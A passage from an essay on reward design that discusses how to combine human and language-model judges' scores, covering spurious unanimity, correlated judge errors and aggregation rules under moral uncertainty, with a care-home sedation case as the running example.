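Giving a panel a shared account of the facts before it scores again relies on the same reasoning. Both methods fail if a judge can't set her own beliefs aside. If the first judge is told to assume 50% but keeps believing 75%, she will still trade one visit for three, just like the second judge.

Drèze prefers to rely on choices that people actually face. He shows that beliefs and values can sometimes be separated if the person can act to change the probabilities or is about to receive new information. In his example, a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores hears of a storm that may miss him, damage his boat slightly or bring down the mast. Taking on a crew would make him less likely to lose the mast, and waiting for tomorrow's forecast would tell him more about whether he will meet the storm. An observer who saw how both possibilities affect the sailor's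 choices could separate his beliefs from his values, but seeing the effect of only one would not be enough.

The method assumes that how much the sailor minds each outcome doesn't depend on which action he took. Drèze concedes that many situations, perhaps most, will not meet the method's conditions. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead offer an economic argument for picking one set of probabilities out of the many that fit. But the beliefs attributed to a person then depend on that argument rather than on anything she chose.

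### Judges who agree for opposite reasons

A developer with a limited budget who briefs the panel only on contested plans may be wrong to trust it on the rest. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country where everybody wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and are glad of it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an international organization no reason to pay for the bridge.

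The same thing can happen on a welfare panel. Suppose two judges are considering a new sedative for another resident, and both give her present care a 6. The first wants her to be alert and thinks the drug has an 80% chance of allowing it. The second thinks she would be better off sleeping through most of the day, and thinks the drug has an 80% chance of making her do so.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean | SD |
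|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if she is alert | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Score if she sleeps | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability that she is alert | 80% | 20% | – | – |
| Score before anyone knows | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 |

The drug has a higher mean than present care and no spread, so it is chosen under every penalty and no system would abstain. Yet whatever the drug turns out to do, the judges' mean will be 5, below present care, and one judge will think the result is terrible. Telling the judges what the drug does would raise the SD from 0 to 4. A developer who briefs the panel only on contested plans would never discover this, so she should also brief it on a sample of the unanimous ones.

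Mongin argues that an outside decision-maker needs a reason to adopt what everyone prefers. A preference alone isn't a reason, so the reason has to come from the judges' own reasons, which contradict each other in these cases. The judges' agreement therefore doesn't support using the sedative, though doing so may still be a good idea.

He also shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree on infinitely many options for opposite reasons. Spurious unanimity can therefore arise easily, though this result doesn't show how often it does on real panels.

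Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, which mean minus SD violates when it rejects a plan that every judge prefers. This violation is a serious objection to mean minus SD when the judges agree on the facts, as they did about skipping the sedative during the daughter's visits. When their beliefs conflict, rejecting a plan they all prefer may be reasonable.

Economists had another reason to doubt the principle that a group should respect every unanimous preference. If members differ in both beliefs and values, a group preference that follows this principle and the usual rules of rational choice either cannot exist or must copy one member's beliefs or values. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoid this result by requiring the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members hold the same beliefs about the relevant events.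 They prove that the group's probabilities and values are then weighted combinations of its members' probabilities and values, respectively.

Averaging the two judges' probabilities and values separately, with equal weights, gives a 50% chance that the resident will be alert and a value of 5 for each outcome. The drug then scores 5, and the judges as a group would keep her present care. The developer needs each judge's probabilities and values to calculate this, and she can't recover them from two scores of 7.4.

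Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that conflicting beliefs can spoil an agreement even though conflicting values do not, because incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken, while tastes cannot be wrong. They count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The sedative fails this test because the first judge should prefer it to present care only if the chance of alertness is above 62.5%, and the second only if that chance is below 37.5%.

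A night companion could pass the more permissive test even if one judge values the comfort and another the conversation. Mongin is stricter, since he thinks unanimity can be spurious even without uncertainty. The more permissive test seems better for a welfare reward, because a plan that people with different moral views support for their own reasons is a good compromise.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that, even when members hold identical beliefs, the 2004 rule can bind a group to a preference that every member would give up if they pooled their private information. It adds that anyone who knew enough about the members' beliefs to apply the rule could already pool that information.

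Mongin gives an example of a shared belief that is wrong. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a white ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each assumes that the other drew black, so both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the total is two.

Five nurses might each have seen one sedated patient wake in terror, dismissed it as a freak reaction, and so reported the same low risk. The developer would learn of the five cases only by asking what each nurse had seen, which is a good reason to collect the panel's evidence before writing the shared account.

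### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Models that learned from similar text and similar ratings tend to make similar mistakes, and a penalty for disagreement can't detect a mistake that the whole panel makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this does to a panel of J judges. In the simplest version, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. Then

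variance of the error in the panel's mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected variance between judges = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second formula does not include the shared part. In an example with two panels of five models each, every model's error has a variance of 5.

| | Similar models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 4 | 0 |
| Variance of individual error | 1 | 5 |
| Expected variance between judges | 0.8 | 4 |
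| Variance of the error in the mean | 4.2 | 1 |

The similar models disagree much less, but their average is much less accurate. A disagreement penalty would therefore be much larger for the fairly reliable panel than for the similar models, whose estimates call for more caution.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared error. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. If five models all give the light dose a 5, the score may be right or all five may have missed the same danger.

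If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, and their errors have equal variance, J judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In tests with models from three families, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent judges. The true number may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. Any mistake by that judge looks like an error the whole panel shares.

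On school mathematics problems, panels of five chose correct answers more often than single models did, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and overrated their chosen answers less. But using the panel's minimum score or penalizing uncertainty did not clearly lead to better choices than using the plain mean. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so there was little opportunity for any rule to do better than the others.

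Detecting shared errors requires an outside measure of quality, and Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two measures whose errors are independent. Good measures are hard to find for open-ended questions. The researchers compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. In the terror story, reports from patients who came off the drug could provide an outside check. In the lucidity story, the developer could compare the models with people, but she would first have to decide whose moral views to use as the standard.

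Models can also share moral leanings. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) describes a survey of 28 models on clear and ambiguous moral scenarios. Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous ones, but some had clear preferences, and agreement was especially strong among certain models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer who chose those models because they came from different companies might have seen little spread on questions designed to be ambiguous.

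Testing the judges on easy cases would not reveal the problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how models and people allocate scarce resources, reports that models can appear aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply from people in contested ones.

### How well model disagreement tracks human disagreement

The most favourable evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, whose DARC system estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's score changes when an answer is reworded. They compared this estimate with the spread of people's ratings on 500 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.65. Of the 100 prompts that people disagreed about most, 64 were also among the 100 with the highest estimates, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

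The relationship may be weaker than it appears. Controlling for the average reward and answer length reduced the correlation to 0.41. Kendall's tau, another rank measure, was 0.31, lower than the 0.46 or so that would normally accompany a correlation of 0.65 if both quantities followed a bell curve. The estimate also missed 36 of the 100 most disputed prompts. Zou and colleagues recommend using it to decide which answers people should check first, which seems right, but they don't treat it as a precise measure of how far people disagree.

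Most of the prompts were not about moral questions, and the uncertainty estimate came from a single reward model. Rewording tests whether that model scores the same content consistently. If the model gave heavy sedation an 8 in every wording, the estimate would be zero however much people disagreed about how to weigh comfort against lucidity.

Results on moral labels are more mixed. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used three datasets in which several people had labeled each text with the moral concerns or values it expresses, such as care or fairness. They trained two older language models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, in several ways and compared the models' uncertainty about each text with how much people disagreed about it. The table gives the rank correlations.

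| Model and training labels | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, share of annotators | 0.253 | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa, majority vote (five copies) | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.505 |
| Flan-T5, number of annotators | 0.092 | 0.202 | 0.478 |
| Flan-T5, majority vote | 0.070 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| Flan-T5, each annotator's label separately | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.003 |

RoBERTa did best on all three datasets when trained directly on the share of annotators who chose each label. This suggests that developers who want to predict human disagreement should include that disagreement in the training data, though even then the correlation for arguments was only 0.25. The form of the labels also matters, since Flan-T5 did very badly on tweets when trained on each annotator's label as a separate example.

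On two of the datasets, text features such as complexity and emotional tone explained more of the models' uncertainty than of people's disagreement. For the arguments, these features explained 5–16% of the variation in models' uncertainty and about 3% in human disagreement. Falk and Lapesa suggest that people's experiences and moral preferences should account for more of the human variation, but they couldn't check this because the datasets contained no information about the annotators.

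A model can also be confident in a judgment that no annotator made. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on datasets about hate speech, offensiveness, violence and unacceptable comments. The models' uncertainty rose with human disagreement, which supports using uncertainty as a warning. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Three of the datasets had fewer than six annotators per text on average, so some of these labels might have had support in a larger group.

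Lai and colleagues also looked for the groups whose judgments least resembled the models' judgments. When they built a model's profile from any of three datasets and compared it with annotators from the fourth, men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa were consistently the furthest from the model. About 21–22% of them fell in the quarter of annotators closest to the model, compared with 28–29% of women aged 30–50 from Oceania.

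The figures were almost the same for Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models, and Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the text both families were trained on. If they are right, mixing the two families would not add the missing judgments to a panel. But the method reduces each annotator and model to three numbers, which may be why the models look so alike. When the profile came from the same dataset as the annotators, the closest group varied from model to model.

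How neutral a model seems also depends on its task. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, questions on which people disagree. When the models answered directly and had a neutral option, they often called a question debatable. When they compared two short texts arguing for opposite sides, they declared far fewer ties. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's balanced answers that it will be balanced as a judge.

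Scoring the texts one at a time made some models more neutral on moral dilemmas and others less neutral. Ties don't always show moral neutrality, because the judges paid close attention to how well each side argued. On the moral, causal and linguistic questions that people had also answered, the more decisive judges matched the divided human responses less well. The judges often favoured saving the greater number of lives in moral dilemmas. A panel of models with that tendency could agree on a verdict that many people reject, and a disagreement penalty would leave the reward unchanged.

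Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on trolley problems covering nine moral dimensions. Confidence varied more between models than within the moral dimensions, so a panel's apparent moral uncertainty may depend heavily on which models the developer chooses. Randomly switching off parts of a network while it answered made its choices less certain and brought them significantly closer to people's. The added uncertainty may help a developer predict how divided people will be, but it comes from random changes to the network, so she can't use it to find out who objects or why.

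## How to combine moral views once they are separated

Suppose the care home has briefed its panel, anchored the scale and measured random error, and the fifth judge's scores still differ from the others. The judges then hold two different moral views. Four hold the comfort view, under which plans A (present care), B (heavy sedation) and C (no sedation) score 5, 8 and 4. The fifth holds the agency view, which gives most weight to the resident being awake and able to choose, and under which the plans score 5, 0 and 10. The developer needs a rule that turns these two sets of scores into one reward. Which rules make sense depends partly on whether either view could be true.

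### Whether a true score exists

If there are moral truths, value disagreement may itself be uncertainty about a fact. One of the two views may be wrong about how good heavy sedation is, just as one side in the terror story is wrong about the drug. The weight on the fifth judge's view then becomes the probability that she is right, and a wide spread is a sign that the average may be far from the truth.

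This supports caution only to a limited extent. If the agency view has a 20% probability, heavy sedation still has the highest expected score of the three, at 6.4. To reject it, the developer would also have to assume that a grave moral mistake should count for more than it does in the average. Even then, the soft minimum would suit her better than mean minus SD, which also lowers plan C's score for the chance that it is much better than most judges think.

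A larger panel also would not narrow moral uncertainty as it narrows random error. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, warns that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, polling people may produce only a "folk morality". She adds that people in a factual dispute usually agree on what would count as good evidence, while people in a moral dispute often don't. Judges might still learn from each other. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, examines what follows for moral beliefs if people must revise their judgment whenever they disagree with someone they should regard as equally reliable. On that principle, the fifth judge and her colleagues should become less certain once they see one another's scores.

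If there are no moral truths, there is no true score for the average of 6.4 to estimate. The SD of 3.2 then measures how much the judges disagree, not how wrong the average might be, so a lower-bound reward would guard against an error that cannot occur.

A judge can still be unsure of her own view. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a series defending moral anti-realism, suggests that she may be wrong about her "idealized values", meaning what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. More reflection could correct this mistake. But two judges may have different idealized values, and one judge's may be under-defined, so that her conclusions would depend on the order in which she met the arguments. A developer could test for this by showing some judges the arguments for comfort first and showing similar judges the arguments for agency first.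 If the order changes the scores, averaging over both orders would produce a stable number, but it wouldn't show that the judges have a settled view.

### Moral, compromise and epistemic solutions

Robinson starts from two easier kinds of dispute. Alice and Bob want to go to the cinema but disagree about whether it is open. Their opinions are evidence, and the sensible response is to estimate the probability that it's open, or to check. Carla and Dan are planning a holiday, and she wants to ski while he wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, so they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because it isn't obvious which of these it resembles, and Robinson finds three kinds of response to it in writing on AI ethics:

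- A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who disagrees with it. The care home might ban heavy sedation without consent, however the panel votes.
- A compromise solution looks for a fair or acceptable outcome, for example by voting.
- An epistemic solution treats people's judgments as evidence about what is right, and often hedges between the possibilities.

Compromise and epistemic solutions can use the same formula for different reasons. A weight of 20% on agency might represent the fifth judge's fair share of the decision or the probability that her view is correct. If ten more people who share her view join the panel, her side's fair share rises, but the probability that the view is correct rises only if their opinions are new evidence.

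Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest, since they require either picking a theory that others reject or waiting for agreement that may never come. She does not think doubts about moral truth settle the choice between compromise and the epistemic approach. One argument for compromise is that a decision in a moral dispute shouldn't presuppose anything the parties contest, including the existence of moral facts. But they may also contest the method of compromise, so that principle would rule out every decision. One argument for the epistemic approach is that if there are no moral facts, nothing is lost by acting as if there were. Robinson replies that people could still have rational reasons to care what happens. And if there are moral facts, one of them might be that compromise is the right response to disagreement.

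Robinson proposes choosing the solution with the least moral risk, which combines the chance of getting things morally wrong with how much would be lost. Disagreement can occur at every level. People who dispute a seat-belt law may also dispute whether to settle the matter by vote, and then how to settle that second dispute. No starting point has everyone's agreement, so every design carries some moral risk. Her answer therefore depends on the case. For example, inferring people's views on healthcare from their shopping would be a riskier basis for a compromise than surveying them carefully.

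The care home example shows why moral risk doesn't settle the choice of rule. Neither view ranks present care last, so it looks like the low-risk plan, but choosing it over heavy sedation loses 3 points under the comfort view and gains 5 under the agency view. To compare those risks, the developer has to decide what a point under one view is worth under the other, which is the main problem for several of the rules below. Robinson says her proposal doesn't clearly favour any of the three solutions, and adds in a note that if no moral facts exist, compromise solutions may be the only ones that make sense.

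### A reward in two parts

The developer can avoid treating both kinds of disagreement alike by calculating the reward in two steps:

R(x) = F(m_1(x), m_2(x), …) − λ × N(x)

Here m_1(x) is the average score of option x under the first moral view, m_2(x) is its average under the second, and so on. F is the aggregation rule, which may give the views different weights. N(x) measures how uncertain the result is because of estimation noise within the views, and λ reflects how cautious the designer wants to be about that uncertainty. N does not depend on the distance between the views, so value disagreement affects the reward only through F.

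This reward gives different results in the two care-home stories. In the terror story, all five judges hold the same moral view, and the whole spread comes from factual uncertainty. If the developer puts the probability of terror at 20% and uses the SD as N, the rewards are the same as under mean minus SD, so with λ = 1 the home keeps the present dose while somebody checks the evidence. If there is no estimation noise in the lucidity story, N is zero and the reward is whatever the aggregation rule gives.

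N should shrink as the panel grows only where the uncertainty comes from random error, not where all the judges rely on the same poor evidence about the drug. To avoid penalizing plan C for a possible benefit, a designer can replace the SD with the gap between the mean and the soft minimum. At β = 0.5, that gap is 3.3 for B and 0.8 for C, and present care still scores highest.

Removing the moral spread from the penalty also removes the fifth judge's veto. If her view deserves protection, the aggregation rule has to protect it. In the lucidity story, with weights of 0.8 for comfort and 0.2 for agency, four aggregation rules produce three different rankings.

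| Aggregation rule | A: present care | B: heavy sedation | C: no sedation | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 5 | 6.4 | 5.2 | B, C, A |
| Weighted mean after equalizing variances | −0.31 | 0.85 | −0.54 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 | 4 | A, C, B |
| Weighted product | 5 | 0 | 4.8 | A, C, B |

### The weighted mean and moral hedging

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a version of the weighted mean called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Each moral theory gives an option a number for how much reason there is to choose it, and the weights are the probabilities that the theories are correct. They support the rule on the grounds that people already treat uncertainty about consequences this way. The rule is also a form of moral hedging, since it accounts for both how likely a theory is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. For example,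 under this rule, someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine but might be a grave wrong has some reason to avoid it.

The main objection is that the theories may have no common unit. If a point under the agency view is worth two points under the comfort view, the weighted means become 6 for A, 6.4 for B and 7.2 for C, and the home should stop the sedation. C wins at any exchange rate above 1.6. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a wider family of rules, and suggests that they fail because comparisons of value between moral theories are meaningless. Suppose a utilitarian theory requires killing one person to save five and an absolutist theory forbids it. Someone unsure which theory is right might hedge by requiring that the killing save seven people instead of five, but it is hard to see why seven would be right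 and six or twelve wrong.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, replies to Nissan-Rozen and other critics that some theories share enough content to supply a unit. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good as well. One theory counts only pleasure. The other counts both and fixes how much beauty is worth one unit of pleasure. If the theories agree about the value of pleasure, Clara can measure everything in units of it. With probability p for the theory that counts only pleasure, an option's expected value is

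pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

The care-home views could be related in the same way. Suppose the fifth judge values comfort as her colleagues do but also counts lucidity. Her scores of 5, 0 and 10 are the comfort scores of 5, 8 and 4 plus lucidity values of 0, −8 and +6. Adding 20% of the lucidity values to the comfort scores gives 5, 6.4 and 5.2, which are the weighted means in the table. This justification for the sum fails if she values comfort less than her colleagues do, or in a different way. Tarsney argues that hedging is reasonable between theories that can be compared. He does not claim that all theories can be, so cases where comparison fails are no objection to hedging in general. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) likewise argues that how theories should be combined depends on their content, including the metaethical claims behind them.

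Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, suggests that a common unit is easiest to justify when one person builds both views herself. Inti wants to eat a fish but has conflicting intuitions about animals. If animal suffering hardly matters, she gives eating the fish +1 and avoiding it −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, she gives eating −6 and avoiding −1 in the same unit. If the two assumptions are equally likely, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she doesn't eat the fish. A man who is unsure because two philosophers disagree has no such unit, since nothing guarantees that their scales match.

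A panel is more like the man with two philosophers, because its views come from different people. The developer can bring it closer to Inti's position by asking every judge to score every plan under both views, in one sitting and in the same unit. A nurse who favours comfort would first score the plans by her own view, then say how much better or worse each would be if the fifth judge were right about lucidity. Judges may disagree about the exchange rate, but the developer would then have several estimates of it, rather than a rate set by how people happened to use the scale.

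The weighted mean is also vulnerable to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory with little support decides the outcome because its stakes are large enough. On an unlimited scale, a score of −1,000 from a view with a weight of 1% could lower heavy sedation's reward by 10 points. On the panel's scale from 0 to 10, the same view can change a reward by at most 0.1. The limit prevents fanaticism, but it would also understate stakes that really were that large.

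### Giving each view the same variance

When no common unit is available, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend equalizing the variances. The developer standardizes each view's scores before taking the weighted average, so that a view's influence depends on its weight and not on the size of its numbers. As with standardizing individual judges' scores, plan C falls from second place to third, and the agency view's higher stakes are removed even if they are real. Plan C now overtakes heavy sedation only if the agency view has a weight above 49%, compared with 29% for the plain mean.

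The result also depends on which options are included. With equal weights on the two views, C beats B by 0.12 to 0.07 among the three original plans. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan, hiding the present dose in the resident's food, and it scores 5 for comfort and 0 for agency. Nobody would choose this plan, since present care is just as comfortable and doesn't deceive her. But adding it changes both variances, and B then beats C by 0.38 to 0.25.

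Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found the same problem in early experiments with simulated agents that faced trolley problems on a small grid. The agents divided their belief between a utilitarian theory, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harm the agent caused. One test added a "doomsday" action that the utilitarian theory scored at −300 and the deontological theory at −10. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but it used up more of the utilitarian theory's normalized influence than of the deontological theory's, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley.

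One set of experiments compared variance normalization with Nash voting, in which each theory has a budget of votes to use for or against actions and the agent weights the votes by its belief in the theory. When the agent faced a single dilemma, both theories used all their votes on it, so the theory with more support won however many lives were at stake. When the same budget had to cover two dilemmas, the theories sometimes saved votes for the second. Another test offered a middle course that avoided the worst outcome for both theories. Nash voting almost never chose it, while variance normalization chose it whenever support for the two theories was fairly even. The worlds were tiny and the moral scores were written by hand, so the experiments show how the rules work but not how a language model trained on them would behave.

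Ecoffet and Lehman calculated each theory's variance as an average over the situations the agent could meet. A developer using GRPO should do something similar, because normalizing within each group of answers would make the exchange rate between comfort and agency depend on which plans the model happened to write. With only two plans in a group, every view that favors one of them would count as favoring it by the same amount, so the view with the larger weight would always win, even if its original scores for the two plans barely differed.

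### The minimum and bargaining

The minimum rule gives each plan its lowest score under any view, much as the 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF did with groups of people. The argument for it is that no side should have to accept a terrible result so that another can have a slightly better one. In the care home, it selects present care, which scores 5 under both views.

Critics of the minimum object that it ignores weights and the size of gains under other views. A plan that scored 9 for comfort and 4.9 for agency would lose to present care, although it would score 4 points higher for comfort and only a tenth of a point lower for agency. The result would be the same even if only one judge in a thousand held the agency view. Like the weighted mean, the minimum works only if a 5 under one view means as much as a 5 under the other.

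The weighted product allows more trade. It raises each view's score to the power of that view's weight and multiplies the results, so the plan with scores of 9 and 4.9 gets 8.0 and easily beats present care. The method comes from bargaining theory, which Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have applied to moral uncertainty by treating moral theories as parties who must reach a deal. In John Nash's standard solution, the parties maximize the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one view's gains by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the views don't need a common unit.

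But the developer has to specify what happens if the parties don't agree. The product in the table assumes that both views would then get zero. If the scale started 5 points lower, every score would rise by 5. The products would then be 10 for A, 10.7 for B and 9.97 for C, and heavy sedation would win. The product is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If heavy sedation scored 1 for agency instead of 0, it would beat present care by 5.3 to 5 on the original scale.

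A more natural assumption is that the resident's present care continues if the parties fail to agree. Neither B nor C is then a possible deal, because each is worse than plan A under one of the views. A lottery would be acceptable under both. A 45% chance of heavy sedation and a 55% chance of no sedation gives expected scores of 5.8 for comfort and 5.5 for agency, and with these weights it is the bargaining solution. Few families would want to draw lots over a relative's care, but this result may be a reason to look for a plan that divides her time, perhaps with a heavier dose at night and none during the day. Bargaining can also work across decisions, if each view is given less say on the matters that are less important to it.

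### Keeping several rewards

A developer can use several reward functions instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) proposes a set of reward functions, each of which leads to a different model. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the care plans, a comfort reward with a share of 80% and an agency reward with a share of 20% would match the panel exactly. Four-fifths of the panel prefer both A and B to C, and four-fifths of the set would score both above C.

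Keeping both rewards preserves plan C as someone's first choice, whereas averaging them would make it a mediocre option. This works well when users can choose between models, or when the system can show the family both plans and explain the priorities behind each. It works less well when the system must act alone, because the resident can have only one plan at a time. Picking a reward at random would give her an 80% chance of heavy sedation, and any other way of picking would still need an aggregation rule.

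### Weights that change from option to option

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that fixed weights are a mistake because a moral theory can be more reliable in some situations than in others. Surveys usually measure support for moral theories with simple, abstract dilemmas. But in practice, a theory that depends on predicting consequences should count for less when a machine has little time to predict them, and a theory made of fixed rules should count for less in a case its rules were not written for, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park closed to vehicles.

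Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save either the insulin in the left room, which many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts, or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot gives 60% of its belief to a utilitarian theory and 40% to a theory whose rule is to save lives where possible and otherwise to calculate consequences. For each room, it multiplies each theory's weight by a factor for how reliable the theory is there, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rule about saving lives is reliable for the right room (a factor of 1), while every calculation of consequences is unreliable (0.1).

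| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Theory with the rule | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted mean | 2.2 | – | 2.61 | – |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules that let context change the weights separately for each option. They don't regard this as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. In the University of California, Berkeley admissions case they cite, women had a higher admission rate in each department but a lower one overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

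The comparison arguably counts against their rule, because the departmental figures were the better guide to whether Berkeley treated women unfairly. This suggests that the robot should trust the ranking the two theories share over the total. The reversal also has little to do with whether the insulin will be needed. The right room gains because the theory that scores it higher gets more weight there, while both theories lose reliability equally for the left room, so their weights there stay the same.

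The two-part reward can account for the same worry without changing the moral weights. With weights of 60% and 40% for both rooms, the left room scores 2.2 and the right room 1.2. If the prediction about the blockade is uncertain, that uncertainty belongs in N. The robot would go right if the noise penalty were more than 1 point larger for the left room than for the right, and better information about the blockade would remove the penalty. Likewise, in the care home, doubt about whether calm faces mean calm patients is a reason to penalize uncertain comfort scores without reducing the moral weight on comfort.

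### Who sets the weights

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions only moves the moral decision elsewhere, though developers sometimes present it as a way to stay out of moral disputes. Somebody still has to decide whose judgments count, how to collect them and which rule combines them, and those decisions may end up hidden inside a trained model.

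The weights can matter as much as the rule. The next table shows which care plan wins as the weight on agency changes.

| Weight on agency | Weighted mean | Equal variances | Minimum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | B | A | A |
| 25% | B | B | A | C |
| 40% | C | B | A | C |
| 50% | C | C | A | C |

A developer could publish a table like this before training, so that the people affected can see in which disputes the weights determine the outcome. She also needs to say whether the weights are probabilities that the views are true or shares in a compromise. A headcount is a poor source for probabilities and a more reasonable one for shares, but she still has to choose whom to count, because the panel, the home's residents and the whole country may divide quite differently.

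For decisions about one person's life, there is a good argument for giving that person's own values most of the weight. If the resident always insisted that she would rather be in pain than unaware, the agency view could reasonably get far more than 20% of the weight, and plan C would win under the weighted mean. Giving her values priority is itself a moral position, and someone who thinks only her present comfort matters would reject it. Setting weights case by case also requires a record of what the person valued, which many residents will not have left.

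Fixing the weights in advance, as DecompR does, also stops anyone from adjusting them to get the plan they already prefer.

### How to identify the views

The developer can group judges by moral view, using either the reasons they give or their scores on test cases that differ in only one respect. For example, she might describe two residents who are equally comfortable, only one of whom agreed to the sedative. Three care plans are too few to show whether a judge's unusual scores reflect a moral view or an accident. Many judges will also fit more than one view. Instead of assigning each judge to one, the developer could ask them all to divide 100 points between comfort and agency, then use the averages as weights.

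The outcome can depend on how finely she divides the views. If comfort and agency each get half the weight, plan C beats plan B by 7 to 4. If she splits comfort into freedom from pain, freedom from fear and physical ease, keeps the same scores for each, and weights all four views equally, B beats C by 6 to 5.5, although nobody's opinion has changed. Weighting each view by how many people hold it avoids this problem, because splitting a view also splits its supporters. Taking the minimum avoids it too, but gives every additional view that differs from the rest a possible veto.

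Separating the views also helps small minorities. On an ordinary panel, the number of judges who hold a view determines both how precisely the developer can measure it and how much it counts. With separate views, she can recruit twenty people who hold the agency view, average their scores to reduce random error, and still give the view a weight of 20%.

### Exaggerated, careless and harmful positions

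Judges who know the rule may exaggerate their scores. Suppose agency has a weight of 30%. Under the weighted mean, honest scores put plan C ahead of plan B by 5.8 to 5.6, but the comfort judges can raise B to 7 by giving it a 10 instead of an 8. The minimum rule is easier to exploit. If the fifth judge gives present care a 0 instead of a 5, plan C wins with a minimum of 4. If the comfort judges then give 0 to everything except heavy sedation, all three plans tie at zero and the default applies.

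Equalizing variances stops a judge from gaining by stretching all her scores, but she can still gain by misreporting her scores for plans that have no chance of winning. Reference cases also help reveal judges who give everything extreme scores. Alternatively, other people or a model could score the plans from a written statement of each view. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that computing a theory's preferences is easier than obtaining people's genuine preferences. But whoever writes the statement may misrepresent the view, so people who hold it should check the statement and a sample of the scores.

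Careless judges do the most harm when views are combined by taking the minimum. If the developer treats someone who clicks at random as having a separate moral view, her accidental zeros become vetoes, much as the hard minimum gave extra weight to scrambled marks in Montero and colleagues' tests. A pattern of scores should therefore count as a separate view only if it persists when judges rescore the items and at least one person can explain it. The number of people who share the view shouldn't decide whether it counts, since sincere moral views can be rare.

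A judge might sincerely hold a harmful view, for example that residents of a particular race deserve less pain relief. With a weight of 1%, that view would have little effect on a weighted mean but could decide every case under the minimum. The developer has good reason to exclude it before any aggregation, which in Robinson's terms means using a moral solution first. Robinson recommends looking early for agreement, for instance on basic human rights, so that other methods have a smaller dispute to settle. People will also disagree about which views to exclude, so the developer should publish its reasons for each exclusion and let the people affected contest them.

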